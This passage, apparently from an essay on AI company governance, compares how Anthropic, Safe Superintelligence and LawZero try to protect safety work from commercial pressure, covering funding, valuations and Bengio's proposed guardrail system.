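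Anthropic's leaders seem to have made the choices in Mowshowitz's summary themselves. Neither the trust nor an independent safety team imposed any of them on unwilling managers. The company's structure may still have helped, because directors of a public benefit corporation can defend such choices and the founders' votes protect them from angry investors. But the same structure also protects a decision to go faster, and the leaders who delayed Mythos could also withdraw the promise to pause. Anthropic's record is therefore better evidence for the value of careful leaders than for that of organisational decoupling.

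### Organisations with nothing to sell

Some researchers have tried to avoid these conflicts by starting new companies. A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to its founding statement, the company would treat safety and capability together as technical problems, and raise capability as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead. A safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product, an unusually complete form of separation meant to keep short-term commercial pressure from distorting its work.

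Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. By the end of 2025, Gross had left for Meta, and the company had released no model and published no results that would let an outsider judge whether its safety work was ahead of its capability. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that the company might abandon its plan to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, either because that took too long or because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use.

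Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it cannot lose sales by testing for another six weeks. This only postpones commercial pressure, because investors who buy shares at a valuation of $32 billion expect a large return eventually. The company puts safety and capability under one chief executive, so it integrates the two while protecting both from immediate market pressure. Up to the end of 2025 it had not publicly faced a choice between releasing a profitable system and holding it back, so its structure had not yet been tested.

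LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, has no shareholders. It started with about $30 million from donors. Bengio wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used as a guardrail for other developers' agents, estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

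LawZero is free of commercial pressure, but it has very little money by the standards of the field. At Anthropic's rate of spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would last about four weeks and LawZero's $30 million less than seven hours. LawZero's donors, who fund safety alone, have so far offered a hundredth of what Safe Superintelligence's investors offered for safety and superintelligence together. Safety researchers who leave a company no longer compete for its chips, but they have to compete for money with companies that can promise a profit.

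LawZero does not need to match those budgets if its research produces a guardrail that others can use, but it would then depend on developers to adopt the guardrail. Although a separate organisation can fund research that a company would neglect, it cannot make the company accept a costly result.

### Comparing the companies

The public record probably makes safety structures look weaker than they are. When a structure fails, researchers resign and talk to journalists, as they did at OpenAI, but if a committee persuades a company to wait a month, both sides may keep it secret.

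There are also too few companies to separate the effect of a structure from the effects of their other differences. Anthropic has a trust and OpenAI has a foundation, but they also have different founders, customers and finances, and people who cared most about safety left OpenAI for Anthropic. If Anthropic behaves more carefully, its staff could be the reason for both the trust and the care. There is no otherwise similar developer without such a body to compare them with. Changes within one company would be more informative. OpenAI's committee gained new protection in October 2025, and if the company published how often the committee had objected before and after that date, outsiders could at least see whether the change led to more objections and more delayed releases.
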